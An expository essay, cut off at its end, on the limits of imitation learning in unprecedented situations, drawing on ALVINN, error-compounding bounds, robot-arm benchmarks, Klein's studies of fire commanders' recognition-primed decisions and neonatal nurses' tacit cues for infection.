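# Learning from demonstrations when the deployment situation is unprecedented

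## What imitation learning copies, and what happens outside the demonstrations

Imitation learning is a kind of machine learning that trains a system to act as a demonstrator would. The training data are demonstrations, which record what an expert perceived and then did. Training produces a policy, a rule (today usually a neural network) that maps what the system perceives to an action. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, a person can steer a car well without being able to write a formula that scores steering. Engineers have used the method to help train driving networks, robot arms and language models. Its weak point is coverage, the range of situations that the demonstrations include. Serious emergencies are rare and differ from one another, so demonstrations tend to include few of the situations where a wrong action would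 do the most harm.

ALVINN, a neural network built at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images around 1990, after training on a human driver's steering. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a training run on a dirt road with indistinct edges and a clearly visible ditch on the right. ALVINN learned to drive the road without trouble in that direction, but on the way back the van swerved from side to side. Pomerleau analyzed the network's internal units and found that it had formed only weak detectors for the road, because the road looked so much like its surroundings, and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. The human driver had presumably been watching the road, but the road and the ditch called for the same steering in the recorded direction, so it was impossible to tell from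 the recording which one the driver had used.

A cue is a perceivable feature of a situation that an expert uses to judge it. When a system trained on expert records meets something absent from those records, we need to ask which cues guided the expert, whether training could have captured them, and when the system should have deferred, meaning stopped acting and handed the decision to a person. These questions are easy to answer for ALVINN. The driver used the edges of the road, a second training run in the opposite direction could have captured them, and the system should have deferred no later than its first swerve. The questions are much harder when the demonstrator is a fire commander or a nurse who cannot say which cues revealed the danger.

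### Behavior cloning, step by step

ALVINN learned to steer by behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action from the recorded situation. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes. The computer reduced each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and paired it with the driver's steering direction. The network produced its own steering direction from each image, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusted the network's connections to reduce the difference between the two directions. After training, the driver let go of the wheel and the network steered the van.

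The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents much the same recipe. Given a set of expert demonstrations, the engineer chooses a model and a loss, which is a number that grows with the difference between the predicted action and the expert's. For policies that output probabilities, the usual loss is the sum of −log π(a|o) over all recorded pairs, where o is the observation, a is the expert's action, and π(a|o) is the probability the policy assigns to a. Training lowers this sum by making the expert's actions more probable.

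The system therefore receives only pairs of states and actions from the expert. These pairs don't include the expert's reasons, the options the expert considered and rejected, or what the expert expected to happen next. According to *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025), the central limitation of behavior cloning is that it teaches only what the expert did in the states the expert visited.

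Pomerleau saw that a good driver, who keeps to the middle of the road, never shows the network how to get back from the edge. He used software to create the missing examples by shifting and rotating each image into 14 more views, as if the van were elsewhere on the road, and computing a corrected steering direction for each. This worked because road geometry is simple enough to calculate the right answer. There is no similar way to calculate what a nurse would have done for a patient she never saw.

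### How small errors compound

The trouble at the edge of the road is an example of a general problem. The policy trains only on situations that the expert's actions led to, but during deployment its own actions affect what it encounters next. One mistake can lead to a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, where further mistakes are likely.

Suppose a run consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the chance that the policy departs from the expert's action in a situation of the kind the expert meets. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) repeats a theorem from earlier work by two of the three researchers, which states that the total cost of behavior cloning exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps,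 with probability about ε at each, and can affect every step after it. In the worst case the policy never recovers, and each of the remaining steps, at most T, has the full cost of 1. Multiplying these together gives T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the ceiling is 10, so a policy that matches the expert 999 times in a thousand may lose the equivalent of ten completely bad steps in a run of a hundred. Real tasks can come near this ceiling. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes in one sequence-prediction problem, and it gives about 4.7 with these values.

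The proposed remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy first learns from the expert's runs. Then it runs by itself, and the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the right action. The policy trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the policy reaches error rate ε on the situations that its own actions produce, the ceiling falls to uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the ceiling in the example is 0.1 instead of 10 (the full theorem adds a constant that does not grow with T).

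Two conditions in that result matter for emergencies. First, ε is now an error rate over a wider and messier set of situations, where 0.001 may be harder to reach. Second, u stays small only where mistakes are recoverable. Where one wrong action decides the outcome, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. DAgger also needs an expert who can label practice runs. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that it remains a standard method in robotics. However, DAgger extends coverage to situations that the policy's own errors lead to, and not to those that arise from outside causes and never came up in a practice run. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes the same reservation about corrective feedback in general.

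These figures are all upper bounds, and policies often do far better in practice. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cloned a driving simulator's autopilot from about 3.3 hours of recordings. The policy makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. At ε = 0.001, the quadratic bound for one minute would be 1,440 mistakes, more than the 1,200 possible if every step went wrong, so the theorem rules out nothing. Yet the policy drove for hours without a collision, on training routes and on others, and sometimes returned to its lane after leaving the road. (These are Kieto's own observations, not benchmark results, and the policy received route points from the simulator's map.) However, the roads were empty, the recordings contained no traffic or pedestrians, and the autopilot ignored lights and signs. Hours of driving without a collision on such roads are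 no evidence of how the policy would respond if a child stepped into the road.

### Better bounds, and where they stop

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that the growth with T² is not inherent in learning from records alone. It analyzed behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss given above. Let n be the number of recorded runs, R the most that a run can earn, and |Π| the number of policies among which training chooses. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy falls short of the expert by at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n. T does not appear in this bound, so with a thousand runs, a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.14 whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T, and the bound then grows in proportion to T rather than T².

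The proof counts whole runs instead of single steps. The expert and imitator pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The proof relies on strong assumptions: the expert's policy must be among the candidates, the same policy must serve at every step, new runs must take place in the same environment as the recorded ones, and the expert must always respond to the same situation in the same way. Human experts vary in their responses, and Foster and colleagues proved that for such experts the number of recorded runs needed can again grow with the square of T.

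Physical control is also harder to imitate because a policy can only approximate a continuous action such as a steering angle, whereas it can reproduce a word or a chess move exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, with continuous actions, the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This holds for smooth, deterministic policies even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, and so can plain behavior cloning if the expert's recorded runs cover a wide enough range of states.

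None of these bounds covers situations outside the demonstrations, and no better proof will change that. Two experts can act identically in every recorded situation and differently in a new one. Their records are then the same, so a method that uses only the records cannot determine which expert it is supposed to imitate. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) state that even infinitely many demonstrations leave the expert's actions undetermined where the situations of the new environment do not overlap with those of training, and they respond with a policy that can stop.

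### Three kinds of novelty

Many new situations are harmless. Kieto's policy also drove in a simulated town with curved multi-lane roads, although all its demonstrations came from two small towns with two-lane streets. The markings and bends were new, but keeping to the lane was still right. A situation is unprecedented in the troublesome sense when it lies outside the demonstrations' coverage in a way that changes the right action. That can happen through a new combination of familiar parts, a new element, or a change that makes the usual action wrong.

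Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, produced all three with simulated robot arms. They tested vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. These models score above 90 percent on LIBERO, the standard benchmark. One model could place a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed at the new combination of doing one and then the other. In another scene, the researchers put a new element in a familiar place by replacing a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup. Told to pick up the dressing, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the gripper still went to where it had stood and closed on nothing. Moving the target was enough to cause failure. When it was moved more than 0.2 units, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero,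 while their stronger successor, π0.5, lasted until about 0.4.

The empty grasp and ALVINN's return trip along the ditch belong to the third kind, a change that makes the usual action wrong. Goel and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, a car trained only on dry, sunny roads that attempts a normal turn in a blizzard. The kinds overlap (with soup on the table, the usual grasp was wrong too), but they require different abilities. A new combination requires putting known actions together in a new order, and a new element requires noticing that something is unknown. In the blizzard, the car would need some representation of the grip that makes the usual turn work, which the recorded steering angles don't include.

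Many of these failures happen because the policy relies on a cue that happened to match the right action in its demonstrations. In *LTM* (2026), researchers asked a robot running π0.5 to move between one and four objects out of a box. It tended to stop when the number of objects left was close to the average number left in its training scenes. It succeeded in 11 percent of trials, while a version with a memory of its own past actions succeeded in 82.5 percent. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a similar pattern with instructions. When the experimenters named a different target in the same scene, the arm nearly always went for the old one. More demonstrations of the same sort would not help in either case, because a policy can learn to distinguish the accidental cue from the right action only from records where the two don't match.

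### How far present systems are imitators

Language models first learn by imitation, predicting the next word of human text. Foster and colleagues treat this as behavior cloning, where the text so far is the situation and the next word is the action. In a second phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to scores for its outputs instead of examples to copy. Jain and colleagues point out that prediction alone, even on text from the whole internet, was not enough to build robust systems. A current language model's recommendation in a crisis is therefore more than a prediction of what a person would have written. It is also shaped by what the scores rewarded, and it can be something no demonstrator ever did. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go, was trained in the same order before this. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) reports that the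 program's network started from human games.

Driving systems have long mixed methods. Pomerleau combined a road-following network with an obstacle-avoiding one, using a hand-written rule that let the road follower steer unless the other network output a sharp turn. Commercial systems now combine imitation of recorded driving with reinforcement learning in simulation and explicit rules, so a robotaxi's behavior at an unfamiliar intersection may come from any of these.

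Training for robot arms remains the closest to pure imitation. Jain and colleagues describe the common approach as collecting more demonstrations and training more expressive models on them. In their experiments, even with five to ten times as many demonstrations, cloned policies still performed worse than a method that also learns to predict the results of its actions. Some developers now add reinforcement learning after the demonstrations. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the policy may then narrow to a single way of doing the task and lose the alternatives it would need when the scene changes.

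A comparison from Apple puts the whole approach in doubt. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose AI models direct control of robot arms, with no robot demonstrations. On the altered LIBERO scenes, Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 95.2 percent of episodes, against 34.9 percent for π0.5 after training on the benchmark's demonstrations. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, Gemini reached 85.6 percent, while the best entries from two leading families of specialist policies reached 49.2 and 42.9 percent. In 108 trials on real arms, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 104 times, FLUX 3 Action (a specialist policy) 49 times and π0.5 30 times, although only Claude could resume after the arm's controller had halted on an error. The general models also found procedures nobody had given them. One pushed a flat book to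 the edge of the table so that the gripper could grasp it. Another time, a fruit was too wide to grasp, so the arm pinned it against a heavier object, slid the gripper underneath and lifted it.

These results show that demonstrations of the task itself are not the only source of competent action, and that for unfamiliar scenes they may be a poor one. They do not show that a system can do without human examples, since general-purpose models are trained on a vast amount of human writing before they move an arm. The arms also had all the time they needed, so they did not improvise in the full sense, which means devising and carrying out a new procedure under time pressure because no known one fits. A successful trial took Claude 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds of reasoning, and took FLUX 3 Action 44 seconds.

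## Fire commanders: how experienced officers decide in unusual fires

An officer in command at a fire often has to decide in seconds, while a robot arm can reason for minutes before it moves. In 1985 an Ohio research company studied how such officers decide, with funding from the US Army, which wanted better decision aids for its own command staff. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports that at most decision points the officers had thought of only one option. The researchers had expected them to weigh two against each other. In most cases, however, the officers were not dealing with anything unprecedented.

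### The interviews

The researchers interviewed 26 officers from seven fire departments. Sixteen were chiefs, and the rest were captains and lieutenants. They had 23 years of experience on average, and none had less than 12. Each officer described an incident that had been a challenge to command or was out of the ordinary in some way. This produced 32 accounts, covering 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. (One huge fire, at an oil pumping station, counts as three.)

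The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then arranged the events on a timeline and went through it step by step. They asked what the officer had seen and known, what the goal was, which other options the officer had considered, and how someone with less experience might have gone wrong.

A decision point was any moment at which the officer could have done something else. The officers rarely thought of these moments as decisions, so the researchers had to infer them. They counted 156, with one to ten per incident. If an officer could name no alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, and sometimes they suggested an option themselves. Many of the alternatives in the data are therefore hypothetical, although the actions are the officers' own.

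### What happened at 156 decision points

The officers estimated that they made 122 of the 156 decisions in less than a minute and another 15 in one to two minutes. All nine decisions that took more than five minutes came from the pumping station fire, which the researchers tabulated separately because the local firefighters had no experience with that kind of fire.

| Strategy | What the officer did | Pumping station (22 decisions) | All other incidents (134 decisions) |
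|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Recognized a familiar type of situation and took the action that goes with it | 10 | 114 |
| Analogue | Was reminded of one particular earlier incident | 0 | 3 |
| Deliberated | Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 |
| Constructed | Devised an option for an unfamiliar situation | 4 | 7 |
| Option selection | Chose among options that someone else supplied | 0 | 0 |
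| Procedural rule | Followed a rule that a novice could have applied safely | 0 | 0 |

Prototypes and analogues account for 127 of the 156 decisions, the "over 80 percent" in the study's summary. Officers compared options in 18 decisions, just under 12 percent. Even then, they usually considered only one or two factors, such as safety or time. For example, one chief had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned. He could use what was left of them or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

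The officers also rarely reasoned from particular past fires, although the researchers had expected them to. In one exception, an officer saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and had the crowd moved back. The officers had generally been to so many similar fires that the individual cases had merged in memory. They could recognize a typical house fire without being able to list the fires they had learned from.

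These figures depend on the officers' memories and on how the researchers coded their accounts. Eleven of the incidents were less than three months old, but four were more than five years old. The researchers criticized one another's coding but did not measure how often two coders agreed. When an officer answered "immediately", they recorded a time of under a minute. The recorded times cover only the choice of action, not the time spent working out what was happening. Officers may also have compared options without being aware of it. Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, concede that they cannot rule this out, though they doubt that anyone can do such an analysis in less than a minute. In the study's favor, the interviewers were looking for comparisons and asked about other strategies only when they found none.

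A more serious limit is that nobody graded the decisions. The researchers wanted to know how the officers decided, and mention that some decisions were mistakes. Their study is good evidence that experienced officers rely on recognition, but much weaker evidence that recognition served them well.

### The recognition-primed decision, step by step

Klein and colleagues called the main pattern a recognition-primed decision. In their account, the commander first recognizes the situation as a familiar type. That recognition includes knowing which goals are realistic, which cues deserve attention, what to expect next, and what action is typical.

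In the simplest case, the commander takes the typical action at once. If there is time, the commander first imagines carrying it out in this situation, then goes ahead if it seems likely to work, modifies it if it almost works, and rejects it if it fails. After rejecting an action, the commander tests the next most typical one in the same way. The commander never has to rank options, and takes the first one that seems good enough, even if a better one exists.

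A fire in a four-story apartment building illustrates the four parts. The captain saw no smoke from the front, went down to the basement and found the laundry chute burning. He judged that it was a vertical shaft fire that had just started. The goal was to put it out, the cue to watch was how far it had climbed, and he expected that his crews could get above it in time. The typical action was to send hoses to the lower floors. But the crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor, and back at the front he saw smoke from under the roof. He pictured the fire reaching the top of the chute and spreading along the fourth-floor hall. Now the whole building was in danger and the goal was to get people out. His priority became protecting the front stairway, which he had ignored until then. His crews, with reinforcements, evacuated about 20 people, but the building was gutted.

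A rescue from a highway overpass shows that imagining an action before taking it can reveal some problems and miss others. A semiconscious woman was lying face down across the metal supports of a road sign, and two firefighters had climbed out to hold her. The lieutenant first considered the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A second standard device, a strap, had the same problem, and he could not think of a way to adapt it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which has one buckle and fastens from behind. He reached this decision in less than a minute. The improvised solution failed because ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman was so slender that she slid through. She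 survived because a crew on a ladder below caught her. The lieutenant realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists.

In his mental run-through, the lieutenant caught the problem with the harness but missed the problem with the belt. He knew how harnesses behave on victims, but nobody had used a ladder belt that way before. Commanders depend most on imagination when they improvise a new procedure, which is also when it is least reliable, because they have the least experience to draw on.

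### When an expectation fails

Expectations also let a commander notice that their recognition of the situation was wrong. In the full version of the model, a commander whose expectations are violated starts over, gathering more information and reassessing the situation.

The best example in Klein and colleagues is a fire that took place about ten years before the interview. A captain led a hose crew into a house that showed smoke but no flames. From the living room they saw flames occasionally shooting up in the next room. He took it for an ordinary house fire with its source on that floor, and had his crew spray it. He expected the water to cool the room, but the flames kept coming back and the room stayed unusually hot, which he could feel because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. The fire was also strangely quiet for so much heat. He had no idea what was wrong, but he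 ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor of the next room collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement, where the water could not reach it and the floor muffled the noise.

The captain attributed his order to leave to a sixth sense. The researchers attribute it to a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of water, which normally go together. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on an old memory. The study says in one passage that the crew had been out for less than a minute when the floor fell, but in another that the captain was still inside and escaped through a window.

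Suppose someone had recorded this fire as a demonstration for an imitation learner. The captain relied on the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect. A camera would have captured the flames and the sudden retreat, but none of the reasons for it. A microphone and a heat sensor could have supplied the first two cues, though quiet is a warning only in combination with heat, and a system would need to have encountered that combination before. The third cue appears only over time. To use it, a policy would have to remember what the hose had been doing and predict what the water should have done by now, and behavior cloning from single images does neither.

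The captain also had a good fallback, since leaving the house was right whether or not he knew where the fire was. He only needed to notice that something was wrong. In other situations a commander also needs to work out what he has misunderstood, and a violated expectation may not be enough for that. Klein and colleagues also apply their model to an Israeli general who was following an aircraft that had strayed off course. He was willing to treat it as a commercial flight until the pilot appeared to prepare for landing and then fled west. The general tried to imagine why a legitimate pilot would do this, found no plausible explanation, and ordered the plane forced down. It was a Libyan airliner that had lost its way, and most of the people on board died. Like the captain, the general noticed a violated expectation, but he replaced a correct reading of the situation with a wrong one.

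No one knows how often this warning works. Only three of the 156 decisions in the 1985 study came from a mismatch, and officers who missed such a warning could not have reported it.

### The cues on a fire commander's list

Klein and colleagues also compiled a checklist of what the officers took into account:

- **The problem:** the color, amount and toxicity of the smoke; the amount and location of the fire; chemicals, the potential for an explosion, and the rate of change
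- **The structure:** type of building, materials, special architectural features and age
- **The problem in that structure:** where the seat of the fire is and where it could move
- **Weather:** temperature, moisture, and the speed and direction of the wind
- **Risk to life:** direct signs of people in danger, knowledge of likely risks, and groups such as elderly or disabled residents
- **Risk to firefighters**
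- **The attack so far:** progress and hindrances
- **Resources:** what is available, what the commander needs, and any special needs
- **Goals:** search and rescue, control of the fire, and protection of property

Several of these are things the commander knows or infers, rather than cues in the strict sense, which can be perceived at the scene. In one hotel fire, the chief knew from a recent inspection that the open stairwells would act as a chimney, and he knew where the water connections were. He connected his hoses on the fourth floor to fight a fire on the fifth, where the connections later proved unusable. A recording of what he saw that night would not include the inspection. Commanders infer other items, such as where the fire could move next, from cues.

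Even the perceivable cues often depend on timing or touch. When water hits the seat of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. At a plastics factory it stayed dark, so the officer concluded that the real fire was further inside. His crew reported that the roof felt spongy. Every roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people, so he climbed up to check for himself, then ordered them off. At a chemical plant, the chief had to cool storage tanks with water before he could switch to foam. He mentioned heat waves, swelling, the sound of water on the metal and the feel of the tank under his hand, but added, "I couldn't tell you how to judge it."

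A camera can record smoke color and how it changes over time, and a thermal sensor might judge the tanks' heat better than the chief's hand. The feel of a roof is harder to record. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* later set out to classify such cues from experts' reports, which could help a designer decide what sensors to install. However, a list of cues does not show how an experienced officer weighs them together.

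### Later studies

The 1985 study had no comparison group. In 1987 Calderwood, Crandall and Klein compared very experienced commanders with relatively inexperienced ones. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) summarizes the results, reporting that the less experienced commanders compared options more often and relied on recognition less. When commanders did deliberate, they thought more about what was going on than about what to do. This makes it harder to learn from recorded actions, which reveal least about the part of the task that took the most thought.

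Taynor and colleagues then spent eight days with the teams managing a group of forest fires that burned for a month and took about 4,000 people to fight. They studied 110 decision points and 17 commanders, who had a median of 24 years' experience. This time they coded separately how the commander identified the situation and how the commander chose the action. On a sample, two coders agreed about the action in 94 percent of cases and about the situation in 89 percent.

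The commanders used recognition for both steps at 51 percent of the decision points and compared options at 45 percent. The researchers warn that their coding was stricter than the 1985 coding, under which a commander who compared several readings of a situation and then acted without hesitation still counted as using recognition. Their table has only five such cases, and counting them the old way raises the figure from 51 to 55 percent, so most of the difference from the earlier 80 percent must have other causes.

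Time probably helps explain how often commanders at the forest fires compared options, since their median decision took between five minutes and an hour. The type of decision probably matters too. Commanders compared options at 38 percent of the decision points that concerned their own specialty, such as where to dig a fire line, and at 61 percent of those that involved dealing with other teams or landowners. Taynor and colleagues attribute this difference to the commanders' greater expertise in firefighting, but negotiation may require more comparison even from experienced negotiators. Experts seem to use recognition when they know the task well and have little time, and to use it less when either condition changes.

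At the forest fires, 88 percent of decisions depended on something that another person had told the commander. This difference is encouraging for imitation learning, because radio messages and meetings are far easier to record than heat or a spongy roof. One commander was working with 80 people between steep ridges, where he could not see the fire. He had already told them to go down to a creek if the fire threatened them. When observers reported smoke on their side of the ridge and then below them, he sent everyone to the creek, and the fire followed soon after. A log of the radio traffic would contain most of what he knew and show that he had chosen his fallback before he needed it.

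### Variation and novelty

The 1985 study does not prove that experts act well without precedent. The researchers asked for unusual incidents, and the officers still knew within seconds what to do, but only 12 of the 32 incidents were classed as primarily nonroutine. The researchers chose others because they were recent or dangerous. They also note that many of the decisions within each incident were routine, so an unusual fire can consist largely of ordinary problems.

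One chief was called to a tanker truck that had overturned on a highway ramp and was burning with a full load of jet fuel. He had never dealt with a tanker fire before. He saw that the tank had split lengthwise and knew that an explosion was less likely than if it had broken in half. He asked the driver what the truck was carrying, called for foam, and kept his crew back until streams of water were in place to protect them. Burning fuel, hot tanks and foam were all familiar to him. Then fuel ran into a storm sewer, which exploded behind him. He judged that he could not direct everything alone, so he called another alarm and put the next chief who arrived in charge of the sewers. Most of what he did combined things he already knew in a new way, and when that was no longer enough, he handed over part of the job. A system whose demonstrations covered each of the parts might be able to do something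 similar, although the simulated robot arms could perform two tasks separately but not in sequence.

The pumping station was different. At Christmas 1983, several tanks of crude oil were burning there, and one ruptured and sent a burning wave across a highway to another tank, which held 96,000 barrels. There were no hydrants and very little foam, and the wind chill was 40 degrees below zero. Firefighters from six small towns had never seen anything like it. In the researchers' words, the chiefs were "reduced to the level of novices". They relied on recognition for only 10 of their 22 decisions, and comparisons, made in one conference after another, account for 8. (The text of the study puts the share of comparisons at about 59 percent, which does not match its own table.)

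Some of their measures worked, such as blocking a ditch with salt and gravel before the oil in it could reach a chemical plant. But they could not put out the fire around the rim of the full tank. They sprayed foam from a ladder truck on the highway, and the wind broke it up. Nothing in their experience fitted, so they improvised, having machine shops build steel pipes in about two hours that would hook over the side of the tank and deliver foam from there. The heat destroyed the foam. A first team of outside experts also failed, after their truck ran short of fuel and froze. Then two specialists arrived from a southern company that had dealt with fires of this size, and they knew at once what to do and where to get the equipment. It took a week to contain the fire.

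Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, observe that expertise often shows only on rare problems that go beyond textbook knowledge and that only specialists encounter. The oil fire was such a problem. It was unprecedented for the chiefs but familiar to the two specialists, so whether a situation is unprecedented depends on whose experience one counts. A system trained on the records of six small-town fire departments would have been no better prepared than the chiefs, and more of the same records would not have helped. The chiefs solved their problem by finding someone with the right experience, and they had time to look because the full tank never ruptured.

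## Neonatal nurses: cues that experts use but do not state

Even when a situation is familiar to an expert, a record of it may leave out what the expert noticed. In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a well-known example from a neonatal intensive care unit, which treats very premature or very ill newborns. Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that nurses there could detect that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection even before blood tests came back positive. When the researchers asked how, the nurses at first could not say. Their knowledge was tacit, meaning that it guided their actions but they could not readily state it.

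The researchers then questioned the nurses closely about particular infants and identified a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An imitation learner trained only on adult patients could therefore mistake a sign of infection in a newborn for a sign of health, and training it on more adult records would make it more confident in that mistake.

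In a follow-up, Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital, which makes it less likely that the cues were just beliefs shared on one ward. Agreement among nurses does not, however, measure how well a cue predicts infection. Crandall and Gamblian then built a program to teach new nurses the early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so at least part of what the nurses knew could be put into words and taught. Kahneman and Klein report that the program spread widely in the profession.

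### The critical decision method, step by step

The researchers used the critical decision method, an interview technique developed from the studies of fire commanders. The interviewer and the expert go over one real incident several times, in more detail each time.

Klein and MacGregor begin by choosing a recent incident, usually from the previous three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. They want cases on the boundary between routine and novel, and they also look for errors, which can reveal how people use what they know.

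As in the fire study, the expert first tells the whole story and then builds a timeline with the interviewer, often using a map. Building the timeline clears up contradictions. Klein and MacGregor expect it to bring back details too, because eyewitnesses remember more when they go over an event from more than one angle.

The interviewer then asks deepening questions about moments when the expert's view of the situation changed, including what new information changed it and what the expert then expected to happen. A nurse who cannot explain how she recognizes infection in general may still remember what was different about one particular baby.

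Finally, the interviewer asks "what if" questions about the points where the expert could have acted differently. For example, would the nurse still have called the doctor if the baby's color had been normal? How would a new nurse have interpreted the same signs? The answers suggest which cues affected the nurse's decision.

To get a list of cues, the researchers have to work out from the interview transcripts what the expert perceived and concluded. Klein and MacGregor call this analysis "largely inferential".

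### The signs of one bowel disease

A later study using the same method, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), gives an example of such a list. Militello interviewed nurses at three hospitals about necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a newborn's bowel and kills 20 to 40 percent of the infants who get it. Fourteen of the nurses were highly experienced, averaging ten years in neonatal intensive care, and five had one to three years there. Each nurse described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers then asked for one in which her hunch had been wrong and one in which she had missed the early signs.

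Militello sorted the cues into three groups:

| Group | Cues |
|---|---|
| Early signs in the gut | Growing belly; fluid left in the stomach after feeding; hidden blood in the stool; visible loops of bowel; vomiting |
| Signs of infection | Poor circulation; change of color; change in activity; more pauses in breathing or slow heartbeats; changed need for oxygen; unstable temperature; the look of the baby |
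| Late signs in the gut | Sudden worsening of an early sign; tender, hard or discolored belly; no bowel sounds; visible blood in the stool |

Nearly all of these early signs have harmless explanations when they occur alone, and each is likely to appear at some point during an infant's stay. Fluid left in the stomach, for example, came up in 25 percent of the assessments at the lowest of four levels of concern and in 23 percent at the highest. A system that learned to treat it as an alarm would often call the doctor unnecessarily.

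The nurses judged signs in combination. One or two early intestinal signs made an experienced nurse watch for more. Two or more, together with signs of infection, usually led her to notify a doctor or the nurse in charge, who could stop the feedings and examine the infant. She called the doctor at once if she saw any late sign. She also compared the infant's condition with its own earlier condition, searching the chart for anything that would explain a value out of range. Much of her skill lay in knowing when to hand the decision to someone else, and she could call for help before she was sure.

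Some of these cues would be easy to capture. Charts can hold belly measurements, temperatures and stool tests, and a policy that received the whole series could learn how they change. The baby's appearance is harder to capture. Unless a nurse describes it in writing or a camera films it, the record includes only the phone call to the doctor that followed.

### What the interviews can and cannot establish

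Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision. They cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often misreport the causes of their own judgments. A nurse may sincerely say she reacted to the baby's color when she reacted to how the baby moved. Asking about a specific case makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. A stronger test would be to vary one cue at a time in simulated cases and check whether the nurse's judgment changes.

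The interviews also have a selection problem. Klein and MacGregor point out that people recall vivid events more easily, which affects the incidents they describe. Militello asked about false alarms and misses, which helps, but a nurse can only report a miss that she later learned about. Nobody can calculate from such interviews how often the nurses' suspicions were correct.

Militello expected the experienced nurses to use different strategies from the others and was surprised to find few differences. She suggests that her less experienced group was still too experienced, since all five had been nurses for at least two years. She may be right, but with only five nurses in that group, the study could also easily have missed a difference.

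The interviews are best at producing candidate cues that a designer would not otherwise have thought to record. Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016) used them this way in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, comparing how novices and experts notice and interpret signs of sepsis to design training. Testing whether a candidate cue predicts infection requires patient data.

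When a record does contain every cue, a simple imitator can do better than the expert it copies. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment that Goldberg published in 1970, in which 29 clinicians used scores on the 11 scales of a personality test to judge whether patients, 861 in all, were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that weighted the 11 scores to reproduce that clinician's judgments. On new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, apparently because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same case. But the formulas used all the information the clinicians had, whereas a nurse at the bedside has far more information than the chart contains.

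A nurse's conclusion can be recorded even when the cues behind it are not. In *Data vs Intuition*, Edelson, Carey and colleagues added a yes-or-no label for nurses' judgment to two early-warning scores for hospital patients. They measured how well each tool ranked patients who deteriorated above those who did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better score reached 0.78 alone and 0.75 with the label, and the label alone reached 0.56. The label performed poorly, but it does not distinguish vague unease from near certainty, and Edelson and colleagues suggest trying graded measures next.

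### A monitor that did not learn from nurses

Engineers and doctors at the University of Virginia looked for early signs of sepsis in premature infants' heartbeats. Before sepsis becomes obvious, an infant's heart rate often varies less than usual and dips briefly. Nurses notice slow heartbeats, but reduced variability is hard to see on an ordinary bedside screen. The team built a monitor that turns both patterns into a score for the risk of sepsis in the next day. They fitted the score to what later happened to infants rather than to nurses' judgments.

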